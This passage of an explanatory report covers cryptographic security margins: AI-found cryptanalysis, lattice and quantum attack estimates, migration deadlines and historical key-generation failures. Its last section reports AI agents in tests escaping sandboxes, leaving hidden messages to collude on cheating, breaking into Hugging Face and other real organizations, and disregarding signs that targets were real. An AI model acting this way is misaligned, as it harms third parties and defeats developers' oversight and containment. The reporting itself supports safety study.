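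| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | 2^90 decryptions, more than 2^70 pairs of messages | Practical to run |

The earlier figure for AES follows from the size of the speedup. Claude also sped up attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, but by less than a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits.

The AES search nearly ended in its first runs, when Claude concluded that AES was the most studied cipher in existence and that there was nothing easy left to find. The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try, and later had to tell Claude not to switch to a different cipher. A few such messages were enough to keep the search going. A failed search is therefore hard to interpret, because a model that reports no weakness may have given up early.

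A benchmark with a fixed list of targets would help because it records failures as well as successes. Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin have built one called CryptanalysisBench, with 191 tasks drawn from many ciphers. Anthropic plans to use it to track how new models improve. The company says models a year earlier could not break even the most basic ciphers.

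### The lattice papers of November

Anthropic's next results concerned cryptography already in wide use. ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber, protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older method. ML-DSA is a lattice-based standard for signatures. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on the lattice problems behind both standards, with computer-checked proofs. An internal research version of Claude found the results. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of rumors before the publication, including false claims that RSA had been broken.

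Both standards rely on versions of the learning with errors problem, in which an attacker sees many slightly wrong equations involving the same secret numbers and has to recover those numbers. Fully random coefficients would make the keys very large, so the standards use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers determines a whole block of coefficients. This structure might also help an attacker. In a passage that Bernstein quotes on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Kyber's designers reassured users that the best known attacks made no use of it. One of Anthropic's papers now proves that a quantum computer can use the structure.

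The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. If n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the running time is n^(O(log n)), which eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential. An invented example shows why this can matter a great deal in theory and not at all in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(15.6 × log₂ n), which equals 2^(15.6 × (log₂ n)²):

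| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | About 2^1000 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | About 2^1560 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | About 2^2250 |
| 8,192 | 2^4096 | About 2^2640 |

The new attack has an advantage only when n is larger than about 4,600. In the real standards n is always 256, even in the stronger versions, which have more components instead of larger ones.

The attack also actually needs much more computation at n = 256 than in the example. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers, several of whom had received the results on November 16, calls the scale of the attack "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of either standard, even under assumptions that favor the attacker. The best earlier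 attacks need vastly less computation and are already far out of reach. The best known attack on ML-KEM therefore has not changed, so the error in bits is zero so far. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, makes the general point that weakening an assumption about a hard problem doesn't necessarily break a standard built on it.

Much of what Anthropic found was reassuring. It reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes that use unstructured lattices. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography, and CIRG considers the findings meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattice schemes. A failed search is stronger evidence when more effort went into it, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

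Anthropic concluded that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. This seems right even though the error in the security estimate is zero. The designers' reassurance about Kyber is still literally true, since the best attack at real sizes ignores the structure, but it's now clear that the structure can be a weakness. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that came from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

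CIRG still recommends moving to the post-quantum standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine schemes that are based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardize more varied designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

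### The findings that remain secret

Two days later, on December 2, the NSA and two other US federal cybersecurity bodies issued a warning about something else. According to Matishak and Martin, the agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate advisory, the NSA told the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that the NSA identified neither the companies nor the algorithms. At first it was unclear whether the NSA meant the lattice papers.

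On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

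Which schemes are affected, and how badly, can still only be inferred. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed, and he told people to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his remark and a report that UK officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery. However, the NSA still suggests 3,072-bit RSA in its guidance as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. That fits a loss of some bits of security better than a complete collapse, although an agency trying to keep a secret might have written the same thing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

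Without a named scheme or a work factor, outsiders cannot calculate how many bits the security estimates were off by. If Prince is right about the schemes, these findings could be the most important entry in the record.

In a Reuters story of December 7, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI code-breaking research at the NSA's request. One of them dated Anthropic's pause to October. The sources also said the agency was considering one rule requiring people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and another giving the agency the first look at significant findings. On December 8 the NSA said that it wasn't slowing AI and disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

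Whoever is right about the pause, the secrecy makes future survival records harder to interpret, because a survival curve includes only public breaks. If the most productive attackers stop searching or stop publishing, the curve will flatten and schemes will look stronger than they are. This bias isn't new, since the NSA has presumably had unpublished attacks for decades, but it used to be reasonable to assume that academics would publish major results.

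### Years or hours of attention

Finding attacks may depend on how much attention researchers give each hard problem, so Green tried to measure that attention in *How hard have we looked?* (2026), an analysis that AI models carried out under his supervision. They screened about 16,000 candidate papers, kept 2,877 works of cryptanalysis, and traced them to roughly 3,240 people. They then estimated what share of each person's publications dealt with each problem over a moving five-year window. Two researchers who each devote half their output to lattices for a year together add one "research-allocation year".

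By this measure, lattices have received about 1.7 times as much attention as elliptic curves, and overtook them only in 2019. Other ways of counting give ratios from 1.3 to 2.6. Factoring and the original form of the discrete logarithm problem (on which early public-key systems relied) together still lead. The method probably overstates the time people spent, since someone who publishes only on lattices may also teach or run a department. It also leaves out classified work, and according to the analysis, its histories of attacks cannot predict future breaks.

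A second measure is the gap between the largest problem anyone has publicly solved and the size in use. For P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, the gap is 69 bits. For 2,048-bit RSA it is about 35 bits, extrapolated from the factoring formula rather than measured. These gaps show how far existing methods are from breaking the sizes in use. A better method could break those sizes without anyone first solving the ones in between, as happened with SIKE.

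This evidence doesn't settle whether a cipher's age or the hours spent studying it better predicts survival, because there is no list of failures to compare with the count. Claude's results on ciphers allow a rough comparison. AES and Serpent come from the same contest, so they are the same age, but AES won and became one of the most heavily studied algorithms in the world, while Serpent presumably got much less attention. In 2026 the same Claude model improved the attack on seven rounds of AES by 8 to 10 bits, but turned an attack on six rounds of Serpent that needed 2^90 decryptions into one that people can run. It also greatly improved attacks on LEA, which is younger than both. This suggests that attention matters more than age. But these are only three ciphers, attacked at different fractions of their full length, and Anthropic may not have mentioned ciphers on which Claude made no progress.

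The lattice result doesn't fit well with a simple count of hours, because lattices had already received more attention than elliptic curves when Claude found a way to exploit their structure. But the count combines structured and unstructured lattices, so it may overstate the scrutiny that structured ones have had. If the undisclosed weaknesses do affect factoring, and therefore RSA, that would be harder to explain away, because factoring is near the top of Green's list.

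In July, Green thought public-key cryptography was the more exposed side of the field. It needs problems that are easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the key's owner, and people have found only a handful. He thinks there have never been enough researchers to be sure that no good attacks remain, even on RSA. His later count of 3,240 people, spread over several decades and many problems, supports this view. If he is right, schemes have survived partly because few people had the time and skill to attack them, and their security margins are weaker than they looked. In Brown's model, where only the amount of thought matters, a tenfold increase in the pace of analysis would cut a 25-year-old scheme's chance of lasting another ten years from 71% to 20%.

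The case for symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, is stronger. Their designers combine many steps that are quick to apply and deliberately hard to untangle, and they don't need to include a hidden shortcut. Green doubted that more intelligence alone would defeat this approach, because he thought that would take groundbreaking intuition, which AI had yet to show. He made that judgment before the autumn's results, and the attack on LEA shows that a model can make enormous gains on a weakened cipher. But nobody has publicly broken a full-round version of AES, LEA or Serpent. Claude's attacks leave 11 rounds of LEA and 26 rounds of Serpent untouched. AES has a margin of only three rounds, and its seven-round version has been under attack for more than a decade.

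## Estimates of when quantum computers will break encryption

Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, so most forecasts of when it will happen can't be checked yet. But researchers keep revising the estimates behind them. Between 2019 and 2025, they cut the estimated size of the machine needed to break 2,048-bit RSA (RSA-2048) by a factor of twenty. In the latest annual survey, experts also gave much higher odds of a break within ten years than they had a year earlier.

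### What a quantum computer would do

In 1994 Peter Shor published a fast method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer. It uses the fact that the remainders of successive powers repeat in a cycle. Dividing the powers of 3 by 91 leaves the remainders 3, 9, 27, 81, 61 and 1, a cycle of six that then repeats. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 27. Of the numbers on either side, 26 shares the factor 13 with 91 and 28 shares the factor 7, which gives 91 = 13 × 7. For a 2,048-bit number the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, so it can work on all the powers together and then extract the length of the cycle. Shor found a similar method for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Ciphers such as AES have no such cycle.

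Noise makes it difficult for quantum computers to break encryption. Most designs assume that one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, but the computation takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore plan to combine hundreds or thousands of physical qubits into one logical qubit, so that errors can be detected and corrected. Google's Willow chip has kept a single logical qubit intact for more than twice as long as its best physical qubit. Breaking RSA-2048 would take more than a thousand logical qubits, each far more reliable than Willow's.

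### How large the machine would have to be

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer needs 20 million physical qubits. They also list older estimates, including one of a billion by Fowler and colleagues in 2012. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, kept the same hardware assumptions and estimated fewer than a million. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) give estimates for different hardware.

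| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Run time | Qubits × days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 1.1 billion |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 million |
| Gidney, May 2025 | 900,000 | 5 days | 4.5 million |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Under 3 million |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |

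(Gidney rounds his own figures up to a million qubits and a week, to leave some slack.)

The estimated size of the machine fell from 20 million qubits to one million in six years, which is 39% a year, or a halving about every 17 months. The rate since 2012 is almost the same, at 41% a year. But the 2025 machine would have to run about 16 times as long as the 2019 one, so the total work, in qubits multiplied by days, fell by only about a quarter. In bits, size fell by 4.5 and work by 0.4. Size still matters more for the date of a break, because an attacker who has built the machine can probably wait five days.

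Most of the saving between 2012 and 2019 came from better arithmetic. The number of Toffoli gates, the operations that require the most resources, fell from 340 billion to 2.7 billion. Each gate consumes a specially prepared quantum state. With far fewer gates, the 2019 design needed only 28 units to prepare these states, compared with 1,200 units of another type in the 2012 design.

The saving between 2019 and 2025 came about equally from algorithms and error correction:

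logical qubits: 6,190 → 1,409, or 4.4 times fewer

physical qubits per logical qubit: 3,230 → 637, or 5.1 times fewer

The first reduction began with a 2024 paper by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number needs at least 2,048 logical qubits. The paper's method used fewer by doing the arithmetic on small remainders and keeping only an approximate result. It needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which Gidney cut to 6.5 billion. The second reduction came largely from packing idle logical qubits more densely, at 430 physical qubits each compared with 1,352 for active ones. Part of it also came from accepting a slower machine with only six preparation units, so error correction accounts for somewhat less than half of the overall reduction.

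Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the physical assumptions. Nine months later Webster and colleagues lowered the estimate to below 100,000 by switching to an error-correcting code that needs different wiring. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the Webster design connects each qubit to ten others, some of them far away, while earlier designs connect each one only to its four nearest neighbors. Gidney's claim still stands, because the new wiring changes the physical assumptions. If the 39% yearly decline continued, the estimate for the hardware Gidney assumed would reach about 80,000 qubits in 2030, but the factoring forecasts of the 1990s show how unreliable such extrapolation can be.

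The lowest qubit counts are a poor guide to progress because they depend heavily on the hardware. The cat qubits in the October estimate suppress one type of error by themselves, so fewer of them are needed than ordinary qubits. As early as 2021, a paper in *Physical Review Letters* gave a figure of 13,436 qubits for breaking RSA-2048, but that machine would also need a special quantum memory and would take 177 days.

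### Elliptic curves may fall first

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key in 18 to 23 minutes. Daniel Litinski estimated 9 million qubits in 2023, so the estimate fell by about 65% a year. That rate is less certain than the rate for RSA because Litinski assumed photonic hardware and Babbush and colleagues assumed superconducting circuits. The number of logical qubits only about halved, and Toffoli gates fell from 200 million to between 70 and 90 million. The rest of the reduction came from denser storage of qubits and the change of hardware.

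The machine could do half of the computation before it was given a key to attack. It would then need 9 to 12 minutes, about as long as the Bitcoin network takes on average to record a payment, so an attacker could in principle intercept and redirect a payment before it became final. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower per operation, so they would probably be limited at first to keys that have been public for days or longer. But they might need very few qubits. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites a Caltech estimate that Shor's algorithm could run on as few as 10,000 atomic qubits.

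Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that they have a circuit of the stated size without seeing it. They disclosed the resources an attack would need because people who overestimate them may put off replacing their cryptography. Other researchers openly published a construction with comparable resource requirements in June, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), so the secrecy had little time to help. Babbush and colleagues also expect quantum attacks on elliptic curves to have more room for improvement than those on RSA, because fewer people have worked on the elliptic-curve attacks.

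### The annual expert survey

None of these estimates gives a date, because the date depends on how fast engineers can build the machines. To judge the timing, many organizations use the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, an annual survey that Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have run since 2019. They ask researchers from universities and industry how likely it is that, within periods such as 10, 15 and 20 years, someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. Respondents choose from probability ranges, the middle one being 30% to 70%, so Mosca and Piani publish both a pessimistic and an optimistic average.

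In the March 2026 edition of the survey, respondents' average estimate of the chance that a quantum computer will be able to break encryption within ten years was between 28% and 49%. In the previous edition, it was between 14% and 34%. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Ivezic, 2026), a review of the survey, reports that 13 of the 26 respondents put the chance at about 50% or higher within ten years, 18 within 15 years, and 24 within 20 years.

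These figures set a record for the ten-year horizon, but that horizon moves forward every year. The experts now consider a break by 2035 less likely than they did when the survey began. In 2019, half of them thought it likely or very likely. In the latest edition, whose ten-year horizon ends around 2035, only six of 26 put the chance above 70%, the survey's threshold for "likely". Mosca and Piani acknowledge that their first three surveys gave higher odds for the mid-2030s. They attribute the later dip to tighter funding and paused research during the pandemic, and warn against reading it as a slowdown in the field.

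Ivezic's main criticism is that the panel is small and has shrunk from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in the latest survey. None of the 26 is based in China, although the survey treats China as the most likely challenger to North America. Few work for the companies building quantum computers. The survey also closed before the 2026 papers on machine size appeared, and it included no questions about elliptic curves.

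Ivezic also argues that two or three people changing their answers could produce a dramatic swing. That seems exaggerated, because in a group of 26, someone who goes from 0% to 100% moves the average by less than four points, and the optimistic average rose by 15 points. The smaller panel can't explain the whole rise either. If the six missing people had all answered zero and everyone else had repeated last year's answer, the average would have risen only from 34% to 42%. A larger turnover in the panel could still account for some of the rise.

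Both the surveyors and their critic have a commercial interest in the threat. Mosca heads evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum attacks, and Ivezic runs a consulting firm and promotes a rival index based on engineering milestones.

### Doubters and bets

In April 2023 the cryptographer John Mattsson offered a public bet, *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?* (Mattsson, 2023). Three people accepted within a day, including Bernstein, who was already on record as betting on a break by 2032. The bet has a deadline and a clear test, which is whether a quantum computer factors RSA Laboratories' 2,048-bit challenge number.

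Mattsson thought the survey was biased because it mostly asked people who work on quantum computers, and people are often too optimistic about their own work. He wrote that fusion researchers in 1930 also expected working reactors within 20 years. He preferred a 2019 report by the US National Academies, which called a code-breaking quantum computer within the next decade highly unexpected. He also argued that quantum computers had no profitable uses, so investors would leave and the industry would shrink drastically. There is little sign of that so far. Babbush and colleagues list more than a dozen companies that were still developing the hardware in 2026.

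Bernstein replied that a widely used chart of progress wrongly treated algorithms and error correction as fixed. He expected further savings from techniques that encode several logical qubits together, and Gidney's 2025 estimate relies on one such technique. The same mistake weakens a 2020 extrapolation of hardware trends, which gave less than a 5% chance of breaking RSA-2048 before 2039. It assumed the attack would need about 4,100 logical qubits, nearly three times as many as in Gidney's estimate. The hardware trend it projected may still prove right, and one of its creators raised the chance to at most about 10% by 2040 to allow for errors in the model.

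### Mosca's inequality

An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists. Mosca's inequality shows when this becomes a problem:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until a break

Suppose that an agency begins to replace its encryption in mid-2026 and finishes at the end of 2030, and that its records must stay secret for ten years. The 4.5 years of replacement and ten years of secrecy add up to 14.5 years, so the agency needs its old encryption to hold until the end of 2040. If the encryption is broken in mid-2038, everything the agency sends between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 becomes readable before its ten years are up. Judging by the survey, this is a serious risk, since 18 of the 26 experts put the chance of a break within 15 years at 50% or more.

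Finishing the migration sooner protects later messages, but not those an attacker has already recorded. Digital signatures are less urgent because a forger needs a working quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures. Their migration only has to finish before a quantum computer can break them.

Mattsson objects to a single deadline for everyone. Information that must stay secret for 50 years needs new encryption 40 years before information that must stay secret for 10 years. He thinks little private information needs protection for very long. Bernstein's counterexample is the recordings the US government made of Martin Luther King Jr. in the 1960s and planned to keep sealed until 2027.

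### Did the US order set 2030 or 2035?

A 2022 US national security memorandum set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to post-quantum cryptography, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. A 2024 draft NIST plan would deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. On June 22, 2026, President Trump signed an order that moved some of the dates earlier.

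Press accounts disagree about the new deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the date for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, gives 2031, and FedScoop gives 2035 for full migration. The order, which the Federal Register (2026) published, and the memo that implements it, the Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), show that all three dates are real but apply to different things:

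| Civilian federal systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most important systems, exchange of encryption keys | End of 2030 |
| Most important systems, digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| All remaining systems | 2035 |

The order covers only the first two rows. The memo adds other systems with highly sensitive data to the early group and keeps 2035 for the rest, depending on risk and on what vendors can supply. Otto's statement is therefore right for key exchange in the most important systems, but wrong for the full transition. National security systems follow separate NSA rules, which require new purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Google has set its own deadline of 2029.

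Gidney supported NIST's deadlines of 2030 and 2035 even though he didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, because he didn't want security to depend on progress being slow. The replacement algorithms also carry some risk, since the two main ones are the lattice standards whose structure a quantum algorithm found by Claude can exploit in theory. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to make their systems able to switch algorithms with little disruption, in case one of the new schemes fails.

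## Incidents in which the barrier was bypassed

Attackers seldom need to defeat the mathematics of cryptography. Heninger (2024), in *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis*, told fellow cryptographers that cryptography is "almost certainly not the weakest link in computer security", because attackers compromise systems through phishing and similar tricks. A work factor does not account for careless key generation or for broken algorithms still in use. Evidence on such failures comes mainly from incident records, which in 2026 began to include AI models that got out of test environments their developers believed were sealed.

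### Four failures in cryptography

An RSA key is only as strong as the random numbers used to make it. In 2012 Heninger and three colleagues scanned the internet, collected about 11 million different RSA keys and looked for pairs that shared a prime factor. Nobody knows a fast way to factor one large number, but finding a factor that two numbers share is easy. For 143 and 91, three subtractions find the shared factor 13: 143 − 91 = 52, 91 − 52 = 39 and 52 − 39 = 13. The team compared all the keys in under two hours, for about $5 of rented computing, and recovered the private keys of some 64,000 web hosts, 0.5% of those that answered. Emmanuel Thomé, a factoring specialist, estimates that factoring a single 1,024-bit key directly would take about a million core-years, which Heninger prices at $90 million.

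Most of the weak keys came from routers, firewalls and similar devices. These devices generated keys soon after their first startup, before gathering enough randomness, so two of them could generate the same prime. Nobody knows when the first such device went on sale. In 2016 Heninger and two other colleagues found 313,000 vulnerable keys in six years of scans, and little sign that owners had installed fixes.

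In September 2006, a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disabled code that supplied randomness to its encryption software. This left only 32,768 possible keys of each type and size on a given kind of computer. The mistake became public 20 months later, in May 2008.

The ROCA flaw affected security chips that the German company Infineon made and that had passed formal security certification. To save time, the chips' software chose primes from a small set with a recognizable pattern. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the pattern in early 2017 and published it that October. They estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key from one of these chips would take at most 141 processor-years and cost $20,000 to $40,000. The flaw went back to at least 2012, and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards had it.

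The makers of Flame, a program for spying on computers, forged a Microsoft certificate so that the program could pass as a Windows update. They could do this because one Microsoft licensing service still signed certificates with MD5, years after researchers had published MD5 collisions. In 2008 another team had demonstrated a similar forgery with about 200 game consoles in a day or two. Marc Stevens, who later helped produce the first SHA-1 collision, found that Flame's makers had used a variant of the MD5 attack that no academic had published. Security companies discovered Flame in May 2012, when it had been in use for at least two years. The antivirus company Kaspersky estimated that it had infected about 1,000 computers, mostly in the Middle East.

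| Failure | Strength claimed | Effort the failure took | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian keys (2008) | 80 bits for a 1,024-bit RSA key | At most 2^15 tries | 20 months |
| Shared primes (2012) | 80 bits for a 1,024-bit RSA key | $5 to check 11 million keys | Unknown |
| Flame (2012) | 64 bits for an MD5 collision | Perhaps a few days on 200 game consoles | At least 2 years |
| ROCA (2017) | 112 bits for a 2,048-bit RSA key | Up to 141 processor-years | About 5 years |

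ROCA is the only one of the four incidents where it makes some sense to measure the error in bits. At 3 billion cycles a second, the attack's 141 processor-years come to about 2^63.5 cycles, some 48 bits short of the claimed strength. The error was in one company's software rather than in RSA itself.

### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, which run programs and pursue a task for long periods without supervision. Because the tests measured hacking skill, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, with no direct connection to the internet. The agents obtained software through a service that OpenAI ran internally.

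In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for one another. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

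METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the messages to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

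OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents first reached the internet through the service on May 26, and an OpenAI team noticed at around the same time. On June 27 a security alert led on-call staff to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the service, but the staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents overloaded the service with traffic, and it failed. The security team found signs of a break-in, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume on July 7. By July 8 agents were on the internet again. The leaders who handled the July 4 incident did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

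Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. Three days later, an alert about unusual activity prompted OpenAI to investigate, and on July 20 it linked its own agents to the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that no single control should count as fully reliable and that its defenses against outside access must work independently.

### Tests with an open internet connection

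OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Irregular, a security company that runs such tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environment. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Two of the organizations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

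Meta disclosed a similar case on August 6, also from a test by Irregular. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" and promised a report when its investigation is complete. Google disclosed a case in September. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google said that it had contacted those affected and worked with Irregular on changes to the testing. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was also involved in an Irregular incident.

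Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one underlying issue, though others might count a separate failure for each AI developer. For one test, Irregular had invented a company whose name turned out to match a real web address, and some models targeted the real site. Anthropic's three cases came from three different scenarios, so the invented name can't explain all of them, but they all depended on the open connection. They are therefore closer to one observation than to several for estimating how often isolation fails, much like the post-quantum schemes broken in the same paper.

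In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), because Claude had apparently believed everything it met was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that its models had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which still took harmful actions when researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer signs that the setting was real. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

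### How long detection took

The delays are much shorter than for ROCA or Flame, but most of them are still long compared with the two or three days the attack on Hugging Face took:

| Incident | Began | Developer understood it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first internet access through the service | May 26 | July 20 | 55 days |
| OpenAI, access after the rebuild | July 8 | July 20 | 12 days |
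| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Anthropic, earliest case found in July | April | July 24 | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | About 7 months |
| Google | May | Late July, when Irregular told the developers | 2 to 3 months |
| Meta | Not published | By August 6 | Unknown |

If one employee's observation counts as detection, OpenAI's first delay was close to zero, but the company took 55 days to recognize that its agents were getting out and attacking others. OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which one AI model reads the written reasoning of others, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this claim in hindsight, knowing what to look for.

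The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that agents in its own tests had taken harmful actions against real people and organizations. According to ABC News, the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This figure measures only response time and excludes the time before discovery. The institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so the case isn't a failure of isolation.

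Such cases are hard to spot, according to Irregular, because the model in a hacking test is supposed to attack something, so an ordinary security monitor flags its legitimate actions too. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

### Nobody gave a figure for how long containment would hold

None of the companies appears to have published an estimate of how long its isolation would last, or of the chance that it would fail in a given number of runs. METR, which examined the most capable internal models at four AI companies, came closest to making a forecast. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates without humans knowing. OpenAI's incident arguably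 bore this out within weeks. But METR's conclusion has no probability or date, so it can't be scored like a forecast about RSA.

When a security claim states no effort or date, we can't calculate its error in bits or years and can only check whether it was true. For example, Claude was told that it had no internet access, which was false from the start. People who make vague claims are also harder to prove wrong. Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years became famous as a mistake because he had written down a number.

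OpenAI's repair has the closest thing to a measured lifetime. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on July 8, so the repair held for 46 hours and 50 minutes. OpenAI presumably expected it to last longer, since it allowed the hacking tests to resume, but how much longer is unknown.

Anthropic's figures show six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate mainly reflects how seldom a model found the open connection and used it to attack someone. It doesn't measure how often the barrier failed, because there was no barrier in the runs where the connection was open. A harder test or a more persistent model could produce a very different rate from the same mistake. The more reasoning OpenAI's agents did, the more likely they were to join the exchange of messages.

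### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Many security engineers see these incidents as ordinary negligence, because the industry knows how to isolate a computer and the AI companies failed to do it. The Irregular cases strongly support this view, since someone had left a connection open and a check before each test would probably have found it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. OpenAI also made basic mistakes in its case. It gave many agents the same password to a shared service and let the tests continue after an alert.

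Many alignment researchers reply that a sandbox can't be sealed if the agent inside is to be useful. An agent needs software, data and tools, and each is a possible way out. OpenAI had blocked direct access to the internet, but its agents got out through the service provided in place of direct access. Irregular adds that a realistic test sometimes requires internet access, because real attackers have it. If sealing the sandbox makes the test worthless, developers will keep opening it, and safety will then depend on monitoring what passes through.

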